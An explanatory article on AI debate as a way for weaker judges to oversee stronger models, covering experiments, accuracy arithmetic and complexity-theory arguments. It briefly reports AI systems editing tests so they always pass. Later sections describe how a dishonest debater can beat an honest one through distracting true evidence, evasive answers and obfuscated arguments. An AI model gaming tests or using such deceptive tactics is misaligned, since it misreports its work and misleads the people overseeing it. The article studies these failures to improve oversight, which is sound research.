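# When the correct answer wins a debate between two AI systems that disagree

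## How the debate works and what must hold for the right answer to win

AI debate is a method for getting trustworthy answers from AI systems that know more than the people who question them. Two systems, the debaters, answer the same question and then argue against each other. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the arguments and picks an answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way to train AI. The debater that convinces the judge earns a reward, and over many debates both should learn to give answers that hold up against an opponent's arguments.

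The judge knows less than either debater, so debate works only if a correct answer is easier to defend than a wrong one, by a wide enough margin for that particular judge to notice.

### Why use a weaker judge at all

Debate leaves the decision to the least informed party because, for some questions, no better-informed judge exists. Developers train AI systems by rewarding good outputs, which is simple when a program can check them, as with a sum that has a known result or code that has to pass tests. Even then it can go wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) mentions systems that edit the tests so that they always pass. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael gives the harder case of a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation. Someone who doesn't understand the science can't grade that report, and so can't reward a better one.

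*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of work at OpenAI in late 2019, describes hiring a physicist and paying for each answer according to how good it looks to a layperson, which encourages lazy and incorrect answers. An AI system with superhuman knowledge of physics would face the same incentive if its reward depended on human impressions. Scalable oversight is the general problem of how people or weaker models can supervise systems that know or can do more than they do. Asking the system to explain itself may not solve the problem, because people may also be unable to tell whether the explanation is valid, as *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) points out. The sketch, like the original debate proposal, therefore uses a second system of similar strength to look for the flaws.

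The judge can be an AI model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, expect that developers may well use the previous generation of a model to grade the next one, and designed their experiment that way. Their judge could solve about two thirds of the mathematics problems on its own. The model it was grading started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

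### From question to verdict

The experimenter puts a question to both debaters, and each answers it before they start arguing. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes one procedure in which the debate goes ahead only if the answers differ; otherwise the shared answer becomes the final one. On the paper's tasks, which asked models to find errors in another model's work, the debaters' first answers differed in 25% to 40% of cases. Skipping the debate when the answers match saves effort, but it leaves any mistake the debaters share unchallenged.

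The debaters start arguing when their answers differ. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge knew neither fact, and each was enough to change the verdict when it came up. The debaters didn't have to list everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the weather in February. Each looks for the one reply that most weakens the other's case, and the exchange ends when neither expects to change the judge's mind again. A debater that switches from Bali to Hawaii halfway through should lose, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska.

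Debaters may take turns, which leaves the last speaker's rebuttal unanswered, or they may write each round at the same time, without seeing the opponent's current statement. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tried both in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* and found no significant difference in how often the judge was right. In their experiments, as in many others, the models reason in private before each turn, and the judge reads only the public argument.

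At the end the judge names a winner or gives each answer a probability. In training, the verdict turns into a reward. For the 2026 experiment Kenton and colleagues sampled the judge's vote eight times for each debate. If six votes went to one side, that side received 0.75 and its opponent 0.25. The two rewards always sum to one, so a debater can gain only at its opponent's expense. (Their version is a proposer-critic debate, in which one model offers a solution and the second attacks it, but the conflict of interest is the same.)

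Irving and colleagues note that after training, users could skip the debate and take the model's initial answer, because training should have taught the model to open with an answer it can defend. Debate can therefore be used to provide reward during training or to choose between answers when a user asks a question. Most experiments have tested the second use, partly as an easier substitute for testing the first.

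### What to compare it with

A judge might pick the right answer 80% of the time after a debate even if the debate didn't help. The simplest comparison is with how often the same judge is right without help from the stronger systems.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, added another arrangement, called consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions, with no opponent. The experimenter assigns the adviser the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, so a judge who simply trusts it will do no better than a coin toss. They meant this as a worst case of the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, where a model can learn to sound right to people who can't check it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's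 answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

Consultancy is a fairly easy baseline to beat, though, because the coin toss makes the model argue for the wrong answer half the time. Most models would do so less often if they could choose. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, the stronger model chose the right one of two answers on 88% of questions about a text it could read, 84% of questions without a text and 71% of questions with images. A judge who simply accepted the model's choice would have scored the same. Trusting the stronger model is therefore a third comparison, and the arithmetic below uses it most.

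### The hidden-passage experiments

To test these claims, experimenters need questions whose answers they know but the judge does not. Many get them by hiding a text from the judge. Michael and colleagues took questions about science-fiction short stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. For each question, they kept the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and assigned one to each debater. In their main experiment, the debaters were people, most of them from New York University's debate team, and only they had read the story.

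The judge first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, and in 91% of debates that estimate was between 45% and 55%. The debaters then wrote opening statements at the same time and took turns after that. Each turn was limited to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations. The interface highlighted verbatim quotations, so the judge knew that at least those words were genuine. On average, one round could reveal no more than 1.8% of the story. After each round, the judge could end the debate or continue for a small points penalty.

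Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a similar experiment with AI debaters. Their software checked each quotation against the story and marked it verified or unverified. The debate had three rounds, and both debaters presented their arguments at the same time in each round.

In both studies, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. In the all-human experiment, they were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. In the second study, which used AI debaters, human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% alone. For AI judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

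These numbers come from debates in which the debaters hold evidence that the judge can't see, so much of a debater's work is to find the right sentence and show it to the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that some of the gain comes from retrieving evidence and not from better checking. The 2024 results of Kenton and colleagues fit that reading. On questions in mathematics, logic and science where nothing was hidden, debate gave the weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. On the hidden-text questions, giving the judge the article worked better than any debate about it.

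The experimenter also hands out the answers, and so can ensure that one debater always has the right one, while nobody designing a real debate can.

### The conditions

Chen and colleagues give a compact version of the assumption behind the whole method. If both debaters can justify their answers sufficiently, and both are more persuasive when they argue for the correct one, then the judge can reach the right answer whenever either debater has it. Spelled out, this asks for four things:

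1. At least one of the two initial answers is right.
2. Each debater argues more persuasively for a correct answer than for a wrong one. The size of this difference is the persuasive advantage of the correct answer.
3. The debater with the correct answer can supply a sufficient justification, meaning reasons or evidence that this particular judge can check and that settle the question for the judge.
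4. The judge responds to that justification and decides accordingly.

The first condition, that one of the two answers is correct, is easy to overlook because the hidden-passage experiments guarantee it. If both answers are wrong, a judge who can only choose between them can't reach the right one. In training, one of the wrong answers will still get the larger reward. Michael says in the talk that this problem is underexplored, and that it is unclear which wrong answer a judge should reward so that the model still improves.

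The second and third do not always hold together. Barnes and colleagues tried a question about the odd behaviour of slinkies, the toy springs. Videos clearly showed what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a compelling explanation of why. A debater in that position knows the answer and may well sound more convincing when defending it, but can give little help to a judge who wants to check the reasoning.

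On the fourth condition, a judge can fail to respond to a good argument. Elasky and colleagues paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on coding and logic problems, and adding a critic did not help in two of their five pairings. The judges in those two pairings summarised the critic's objection as testimony when they should have checked it, and they did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken. The judges' share of the failure is unclear, because the critics in those pairings were no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

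### How often the correct side has to win

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on these conditions. Suppose both debaters are right on 55% of questions, exactly one is right on 30% (each equally often), and neither is right on the remaining 15%. Each debater alone is then right on 55% plus half of the 30%, or 70%. Also suppose each question has a single right answer, so when both debaters are right, they agree and skip the debate.

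Call the debater whose answer is in fact right the correct side, and let *w* be the share of one-right disagreements that the correct side wins. The final score, in percent, is

55 + 30*w*.

If the correct side wins 40% of these disagreements, the score is 67%, which is worse than either debater alone. At 50%, the score is 70%, and the debate changes nothing on average. At 80%, the score rises to 79%. Even a perfect judge could not raise it above 85%, because neither debater gives the right answer on the remaining 15% of questions.

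Chen and colleagues computed the same kind of ceiling for real models. An ideal judge who always sided with whichever model was right would have removed between 18% and 77% of the better model's errors, depending on the pair and the task. (In the invented example, it removes half, from 30% down to 15%.) Their competitive debates fell far short of this ceiling. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82 out of 100 on a measure that penalises missed errors most heavily. When it debated the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with GPT-4o-mini also serving as judge, the score fell to 25. Some of the harm came from debating every case, even those on which the models had initially agreed. The formula above assumes that debate does no harm in those cases. Skipping them raised the scores, but not to the level of a variant in which the debaters cooperate.

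In an example with unequal debaters, both are right on 50% of questions, only A on 30%, only B on 10%, and neither on 10%. A alone scores 80% and B alone 60%. With debate the score is (50 + 40*w*)%, where *w* is the probability that the right answer wins when only one debater has it. Debate therefore beats A alone only if *w* is above 0.75.

| Share of one-right disagreements that the correct side wins (*w*) | Equal debaters (each alone: 70%) | Unequal debaters (A alone: 80%) |
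|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 67% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.75 | 77.5% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 79% | 82% |
| 1 | 85% | 90% |

So it is not enough for the judge to be better than chance. If the judge sides with the truth in 70% of these disagreements, the final score is 78%, two points below what the user would get by ignoring B and believing A. Debate departs from A's answer only when B wins. B's wins can correct a wrong answer on the 10% of questions where B alone is right, but they can replace a right answer with a wrong one on the 30% where A alone is right. In general, the break-even value of *w* is the more accurate debater's share of right answers in disagreements where exactly one debater is right, which here is 30 out of 40.

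The second condition compares each debater only with itself, so unequal debaters can meet it even when the debate does not improve accuracy. Suppose A wins 90% of the disagreements in which A is right and 70% of those in which A is wrong. B then wins 30% when right and 10% when wrong. Both debaters win 20 percentage points more often when they are right, as the condition requires, but B still loses most of the disagreements in which B is right. If A is right in 30 of every 40 disagreements, the correct side wins 27 + 3 = 30 of them, so *w* is 0.75, the same as the accuracy of always trusting A.

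The 0.75 threshold applies only to a user who knows that A is the better system. A user who can't tell, and would otherwise pick between the two at random, gets 70% of answers right on average, so debate helps once *w* exceeds 0.5. The 0.5 threshold also applies when two copies of one model debate, since neither is stronger. But copies probably share more of their mistakes, which gives the judge fewer disagreements in which one side is right. Chen and colleagues found larger potential gains from pairing models made by different companies.

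To be worth holding, a debate must also be more accurate than the judge answering alone. If the judge would score 75% unaided, a debate between the equal pair meets this condition only when *w* is above two thirds. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that debate left a judge less accurate than answering alone when the judge was the same model as the debaters and no text was hidden from it.

The hidden-passage results are the closest we have to a measurement of *w*, because one side in those debates is always right. Michael and colleagues' human judges were right 84% of the time, which gives a final score of about 84% in the formula for the unequal pair, well ahead of A. Khan and colleagues' AI judges were right 76% of the time, which gives 80.4%, barely ahead of A. Both figures may be too high, because the experimenter in an assigned debate chooses what the debaters dispute, including easy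 questions, whereas two capable systems that choose their own answers will presumably disagree more often on hard ones.

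## The view that truth has the advantage

Irving and colleagues designed debate on the expectation that when two strong debaters disagree, the one with the correct answer will win. Their central claim is that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They support this claim with an argument from game theory, a small experiment and an analogy with complexity theory, but they write that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

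The claim is about lying, though a debater can also give a wrong answer by mistake. This makes little difference in the original argument, where the debaters are strong enough to know the right answer. A debater that gives a wrong answer does so because it expects to win, so the honest debater is the one with the correct answer.

### Why lying should not pay

Debate is a zero-sum game because one debater can gain only at the other's expense. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Irving and colleagues hope that, if the central claim is true, both debaters in every Nash equilibrium will tell the truth as convincingly as they can and look for anything the other has missed.

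Some invented figures show the reasoning. Suppose a debater that tells the truth beats one that lies 80% of the time, and that two debaters with the same policy each win half their debates. A debater's chance of winning is then:

| | Opponent tells the truth | Opponent lies |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 50% | 80% |
| Lie | 20% | 50% |

In both columns, a debater wins more often by telling the truth, so one trained to win should learn to be truthful whatever its opponent does. If the truth beat a lie only 40% of the time, lying would be the better choice in both columns. Lying becomes the better choice below 50%, which is also the break-even value for two equal debaters in the last section.

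A debater can tell the truth on some kinds of question and lie on others. If lies win 60% of the time on questions about statistics and lose everywhere else, the debater's best strategy is to lie only about statistics. The central claim therefore has to hold for every kind of question the debater can tell apart, and a high overall win rate for the correct side wouldn't show that it does.

In the proposed game, both debaters may give the same answer, unlike opposing lawyers in a trial, so neither has to defend a wrong one. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay calling for experiments on human judges, predicts that strong debaters will often tie if honesty wins, because a debater who disagreed with a true answer would lose. Experimenters assign a debater to lie only as a test. If the honest debater beats every possible liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a debater trained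 to optimal play would adopt it.

Irving and colleagues share the worry that training a system to be as convincing as possible may amount to training it to deceive. They considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but nobody has an independent definition of honesty to base the reward on. Two debaters with a common reward could settle on false statements that are consistent with each other. The zero-sum rule gives each debater a reason to expose the other's false statements. This works only if the two are about equally strong, so Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model on both sides.

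### From a broad dispute to a single point

The vacation debate in the last section depended on facts about passports, which a judge could look up. In another example from Irving and colleagues, the judge can check almost nothing. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, see a photograph of a cat that the judge can't see. Alice says it shows a cat and Bob says it shows a dog. Each may reveal only one pixel during the debate, and everything else they say could be false.

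Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit that it is an eye, so he says the picture shows a dog playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to explain why there is none, and his explanation will concern an even smaller part of the picture. Once they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, Alice reveals it and wins.

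Alice can read her replies off the photograph, while Bob has to invent replies that fit everything he has already said, and each invention gives Alice something new to attack. The option to reveal one pixel also helps check claims about pixels that stay hidden. If Alice misstates a pixel's colour, Bob can win at once by revealing it, so when he lets her statement stand he concedes that it is true.

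In the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving describes the same process between experts. One debater claims that quantum computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The other asks for the algorithm. No such algorithm is known, so the first debater has to make one up, and the two argue over its details until they reach some algebra that the judge can do or give to a computer.

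A debate like this follows one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. Bob picks the objection most likely to succeed, so if Alice can answer it, the judge has some reason to think she could have answered the rest. For the same reason, one refuted point has to be enough to lose, even if the liar's other points sound good. (Competitive debaters, by contrast, lose marks for every argument they leave unanswered.)

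The inference from one path to the whole tree is only as reliable as the debaters are skilled. Irving gives the counterexample of a debate about whether black swans exist, in a world that contains exactly one. The honest debater only has to point to the bird to refute the claim that there are none, but if it can't find the bird, the false claim wins.

Irving and colleagues played the cat-and-dog game informally, and the honest player usually won. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* treats this as weak evidence, because people are bad at lying quickly. A judge who gives each player 15 seconds to list details of the picture can often spot the liar, and that trick may not work on an AI system. The essay also describes an informal debate about theoretical computer science in which a layperson believed the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't correct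 the mistake because they hadn't noticed it. In the next debate, the experimenters let the judge ask questions throughout.

### The 2018 image experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Both players saw the whole image. One named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had seen four or six. They could choose which pixels to show but couldn't alter them.

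The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise digits from random non-black pixels. It received only the revealed pixels, and the winner was the player whose digit it scored higher. An untrained search program with full access to the judge chose the players' moves, trying 10,000 continuations before each one to approximate perfect play. The liar could try all nine false digits and won the image if any of them succeeded.

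| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player's wins, liar names a digit first | Honest player's wins, liar names no digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

Irving and colleagues suppose that the gain arises because an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the true digit than pixels that convincingly show a false one. The last column gives the results when the liar did not have to commit to one wrong digit in advance. The liar could then adapt the lie to the pixels already revealed, and won if the judge picked any wrong digit. With four pixels, most of the gain disappeared.

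Most successful lies were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because the rules let players reveal only non-black pixels. An honest player therefore couldn't rule out an 8 by showing the judge a black spot where an 8 would be white.

The experiment compared debate with random pixels, but not with pixels chosen by a single adviser. A later version, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, adds that second comparison, called consultancy. Its judge sees four of the 36 cells in an image, and the main measure is how often the adviser or the first debater names the right class. With a judge trained only on random cells and players at full strength, debate beat consultancy by 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points across six sets of images. But averaging the judge's verdicts over every possible choice of four cells, with nobody selecting evidence,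 did almost as well as debate. At its best, debate was only 2.9 points ahead of that average.

Debate's lead over consultancy disappeared when the judge trained on the debates or consultancies it would have to decide. On handwritten digits, with a judge that also saw which digit the players had named, consultancy reached 94.4% and the best debate 94.1%. The opponent seems to have helped mainly by keeping the first player away from rare combinations of cells that fool an unprepared judge. This may be true only of simple images, where even random evidence usually points to the truth. Neither version tests the narrowing of a dispute, because the players only add pixels and never have to answer each other's claims.

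### How a weak judge can settle hard questions

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory a problem requires, to support the stronger claim that debate can take a judge far beyond its own ability. They replace the human judge with a simple program, *H*, which reads a statement and outputs true or false. *H* runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

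Such a judge can answer the questions in the class P on its own. If one adviser may give it evidence *x*, it can also answer questions of the form "is there an *x* that *H* accepts?" These make up the class NP. Sudoku is a familiar example, since a filled-in grid is easy to check even when it is hard to find. With an opponent who can reply to *x*, the question becomes "is there an *x* that *H* accepts for every reply?"

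A small game shows what those words do. Four counters lie on a table, two players take turns to remove one or two, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Alice claims that the first player can force a win. Bob denies it, and they settle the matter by playing, with Alice first. The game tree is:

- Alice takes 1, leaving 3.
  - Bob takes 1, leaving 2. Alice takes 2 and wins.
  - Bob takes 2, leaving 1. Alice takes 1 and wins.
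- Alice takes 2, leaving 2.
  - Bob takes 1, leaving 1. Alice takes 1 and wins.
  - Bob takes 2 and wins.

Alice is right, because she can open by taking 1 counter and then has a winning move whatever Bob replies. In symbols, ∃*x* ∀*y* ∃*z* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*, *z*), where *q* is the question, *x*, *y* and *z* are the moves, and *H* is true if the moves were legal and Alice took the last counter. The judge doesn't need to know how to play well.

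With three counters, Alice's claim would be false, because Bob could take whatever her first move left. But if Alice takes one and Bob carelessly takes one too, she takes the last counter and the judge accepts the false claim. A single game is therefore good evidence only when both sides play well.

Each further move adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of moves may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in any game with a polynomial limit on its length, such as Go with a cap on turns. It also includes some simulations with exponentially many steps.

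Irving and colleagues use counting prime numbers to show how a dispute about something enormous can end in one easy check. In a small version with the numbers from 1 to 16, Alice claims that there are seven primes, but there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

1. Alice has to say how many primes are in each half. She says four in 1–8 and three in 9–16. Bob knows that the second half has only two, and points to it.
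2. She divides her three into one in 9–12 and two in 13–16. Bob points to 13–16.
3. She divides her two into one in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob points to 15–16.
4. She says that 15 is prime and 16 is not. Bob points to 15. The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

The judge has added up four pairs of small numbers and tested one number. Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but at each split one half would still have had to contain it. If she had said six, all her later figures could have been true, and Bob would have found nothing to attack. Nobody could test every number up to 2^100 one at a time, but a debate over that range needs only 100 splits.

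The judge may not have to read most of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, study a form of debate in which one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a step that is wrong. For a computation of about a million elementary steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step is in dispute and three more for its two inputs and claimed output. They prove that every problem in PSPACE has a debate that the judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. They leave open whether a judge could decide debates between real language models by reading so little.

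### What the theorem assumes

In the theorem the correct side always wins, so *w* from the last section is 1. It has this advantage because the theorem assumes optimal play, and a perfect debater wins every debate in which it has the right answer. No real system plays perfectly, and Irving and colleagues say they have no solid argument that nearly optimal play is also honest.

The theorem also can't support the central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because its debaters have unlimited computing power and find nothing hard. It shows only that the lie loses. When debaters have limited computing power, the relative difficulty matters a great deal, because a liar may be able to build an argument whose flaw the honest side can't find in time. Slides from a talk at ICML, a machine-learning conference, list these limits among the challenges for the earlier theory, along with noisy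 and expensive human judgement. They also list the central claim as something a debate should satisfy. Later protocols, including the one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), try to give truth the advantage through stricter rules.

Irving and colleagues describe the judge in their model as "limited but free of error". It can be far weaker than the debaters, but it has to be right about the last step. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate amplifies the judge's existing ability, improving the judgment of people who are already good enough and worsening that of people who aren't. Nobody knows how good a judge has to be, or whether people are good enough. The judge also needs something to check. If only the debaters saw a coin toss and they can't show the judge the result, arguing won't help the judge find out how the coin landed.

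The claim that the correct side can supply a sufficient justification also assumes that every dispute narrows, within a manageable number of moves, to a point that the particular judge can check. This holds in the theorem because Irving and colleagues can pick a judge program *H* to suit any given problem in PSPACE. A human judge is whoever is available, and nobody has proved that the questions we care about break down into steps that this person can check.

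Some questions are hard to settle in a short debate. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving considers a debate about the average height of everyone in the world. Repeatedly splitting the population in half would work, but it takes more than 30 splits for a fact that should be quick to state. Irving's remedy is to pick one person at random and penalise the debater by the squared difference between that person's height and the claimed average. The true average has the smallest expected penalty, so stating it is the best move. A weather forecast is harder to handle. A system trained on years of weather data may correctly predict rain tomorrow but have no short argument for it, only a learned pattern. Irving had some ideas for such cases but called the problem unresolved.

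When a question is too hard to settle, Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater that admits ignorance and successfully defends the admission. Suppose the question is who wins a board game, and the debate can last only 100 moves. Alice can claim that 100 moves won't decide it, then try to prolong the game while Bob tries to win quickly. If Bob wins in time, her claim fails. The rule could go wrong if debaters learn to argue that nothing can ever be known, but users would notice that. They might not notice if Alice confidently answers a question she should have called unanswerable and Bob can't convince the judge that it is unanswerable.

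## The view that a false answer can beat an honest opponent

Irving and colleagues left it to experiments to show whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. Other researchers have since described debates in which lying is easier. In some, the liar misleads without saying anything untrue. In others, the honest debater knows the liar's conclusion is false but can't find the mistake behind it.

### Winning with true facts

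Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model debate as a game and ask when the winning answer is also the accurate one. Their main example is the feature debate, which resembles the pixel game with handwritten digits. The world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the correct answer to the question is a number that depends on some of them. For a yes-or-no question, yes is 1 and no is 0. Both debaters know every feature. They choose their answers at the same time, then take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has had *N* turns.

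In the model, debaters do not lie about features, because the judge can check any feature and penalise a false report. After the last turn, the judge estimates the answer from all the revealed features, and the debater whose answer is closer to that estimate wins. The judge reasons correctly from each feature but treats the revealed features as a random sample, even though each debater chose the ones that helped its own case.

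An invented example shows how such a debate can succeed or fail. The question is whether a bridge with three girders is safe. Each girder may be cracked, may have a steel plate on its left side, and may have one on its right. A cracked girder is safe only with both plates. All three girders are cracked and have both plates, so the bridge is safe, but the judge doesn't know this. The judge expects one girder in 100 to be cracked, one in ten to have a left plate and one in ten to have a right plate, treats these three features as independent, and so starts out 97% confident that the bridge is safe.

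If each debater has nine turns, the honest one can reveal all nine facts without help, and the judge ends up certain of the right answer. Kovařík and Carey prove more generally that a feature debate leads to the truth whenever each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant features.

With three turns each, the dishonest debater reveals the three cracks. To explain them away, the honest debater would have to reveal all six plates, but it has time for only three. Whichever three it picks, the judge gives each of the remaining three a one-in-ten chance and ends up estimating a 0.1% chance that the bridge is safe, even though everything it heard was true. Kovařík and Carey call this distracting evidence, meaning facts that look damaging and take longer to explain than to mention. A dishonest debater can keep producing them until the judge runs out of patience.

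In the model, both debaters know every feature and can work out what the judge will end up believing, so both do best to open with that answer. In the bridge example, they would agree from the start that the bridge is almost certainly unsafe, and an observer would see no disagreement.

Kovařík and Carey prove that when a question depends on just one more feature than each debater has turns, the final answer can be as wrong as the scale allows. In one of their examples, the answer is "yes" only if every item on a list is true. Suppose ten safety checks all passed, and the judge initially thinks each was as likely to fail as to pass. If the dishonest debater talks about something else, an honest debater with nine turns can reveal nine passes and still leave the judge only 50% confident that all ten passed. With three turns, the judge's confidence stays below 1%.

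For other questions, the verdict can keep changing until the last turn. If the question is whether a contract contains an even number of errors, each newly revealed error reverses the answer. A judge who expects no further errors will be confident after every turn and change sides each time another appears, so the last speaker wins. Kovařík and Carey propose a test based on this effect: if swapping the order of speakers greatly changes the result, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. The test can miss failures, as in the bridge example, where the order makes no difference but the verdict is still wrong.

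Short debates do better on some kinds of question. Kovařík and Carey consider questions with separate pros and cons, such as which car to buy, where each fact counts for or against an answer independently of the others. Each fact has a fixed weight, and the judge adds up the weights. The weights are log-odds, a scale on which a total of 0 means a probability of 50%, +4 means about 98% and −4 means about 2%. Each debater should use the facts that weigh most in its favour, and the order of speaking doesn't matter. Any remaining error comes from facts that nobody had time to mention.

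That error can still be large. Suppose ten facts with a weight of 1 each support the true answer, and two facts with a weight of 3 each support the false one. All twelve facts together favour the truth by 10 to 6, but with two turns each, the judge hears 2 against 6 and picks the false answer. A short debate therefore favours a side with a few heavy facts over a side with many light ones. If the debaters always play their heaviest facts first, no unheard fact can weigh more than the last one its side used. A judge who knows that twelve facts matter and has heard four can then work out that the other eight might reverse the result.

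Debate also gets the judge close to the right answer long before every feature is revealed, if a few features matter far more than the rest. Kovařík and Carey assume that each feature can change the answer by at most half as much as the one before it, and that the debaters reveal features gradually, one binary digit per turn. If the answer can vary by at most 1, the error is at most 1/8 after each debater has had nine turns, and at most 1/32 after 25.

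Kovařík and Carey themselves raise the obvious objection that real debaters can say much more than "feature 7 equals 1". In the cat-and-dog game, Alice can say that a green patch is an eye, and Bob then has to stand by whatever he says about it. Feature debates have neither high-level claims like these nor commitments, and Kovařík and Carey think both are probably critical to debate's success. With them, the honest debater could defend the correct answer about the bridge in one turn by saying that every girder has both plates. The liar would have to name an exception and would lose when the judge checked it.

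But dishonest debaters can make sweeping claims too, and the honest debater then has to find the exception. In experiments with human debaters, the honest ones often couldn't find it.

### Knowing that a conclusion is false without knowing where it fails

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a later stage of the physics debates that began at OpenAI in 2019. The researchers accepted only judges who answered five out of five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges could follow an argument but would find the physics hard. Dishonest debaters used many tricks, such as giving evasive answers or using an ambiguous word and deciding later what it meant. The researchers changed the rules to stop each trick, but they found one tactic they couldn't stop.

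A dishonest debater can defend a wrong answer with what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument, a large tree of plausible steps made by repeatedly dividing the case into smaller claims. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano believe it is possible to build such an argument for every physics question they were studying, including problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At the early branches of their example trees, they saw no easy way to tell which half contained the mistake, so someone would have to look at every step.

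A simplified example comes from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a very large number, and a standard test quickly shows that it isn't prime. It must therefore be the product of smaller numbers, but the test doesn't show which ones. The liar claims that it has no such factors because there are none below a certain size *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. If it could reliably tell for any *X*, it could adjust *X* until it found a factor, which is a much harder problem than running the test.

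The liar can give the same reply to the honest debater's proof. That proof also has two parts, a mathematical lemma and an argument that the lemma makes the test reliable. The liar says one of them must be wrong but it doesn't know which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would defeat a debate, because the honest debater could explain that checking the test is much easier than finding factors, so if the liar can't find a mistake in the easy part, there probably isn't one. In the physics problems, though, the honest and dishonest arguments looked much more alike.

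To produce these arguments, a liar chooses a claim *A* that is about as likely to be true as false and that neither debater can settle. It then asserts that *A* is true and that *A* implies its answer. Since the answer is false, exactly one of these assertions is wrong. If *A* is false, it's the first, and if *A* is true, it's the second, because a true claim can't imply a false one. Each assertion looks 50% likely to be true. Barnes and Christiano show how to split both assertions again in a similar way, which gives four steps with one mistake among them, each 75% likely to be true. After seven rounds of splitting, there are 128 steps, each more than 99% likely to be true.

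Suppose an argument has 100 steps, exactly one of which is false, and each looks 99% likely to the judge. If the honest debater challenges a step at random, they find the flaw one time in 100. The other 99 times, the judge examines a true statement that the liar has defended and the honest debater has doubted. A judge who looks at single steps sees nothing wrong with any of them, but the argument as a whole is much weaker. Multiplying the probabilities gives the conclusion 0.99^100, or about 37%. That is still too high, because it treats the steps as independent. The honest debater knows that one step is false and so gives the conclusion no chance.

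A judge who distrusted all long arguments would distrust some honest ones. Barnes and Christiano drew up two honest argument trees for comparison, and each had around 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in. The widest disagreement on claims at the ends of the branches was between about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

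Each additional step the judge checks helps only a little. Suppose the judge knows that a 100-step argument is equally likely to be flawless or to contain one false step, and checks steps at random without making mistakes.

| Steps checked | Chance of finding the flaw if there is one | Judge's confidence in the argument after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 52.6% |
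| 50 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 90 | 90% | 90.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

To be 90% confident, the judge has to check nearly all of the argument. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone who can make that many checks doesn't need a complicated debate. Both debaters could write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read every step.

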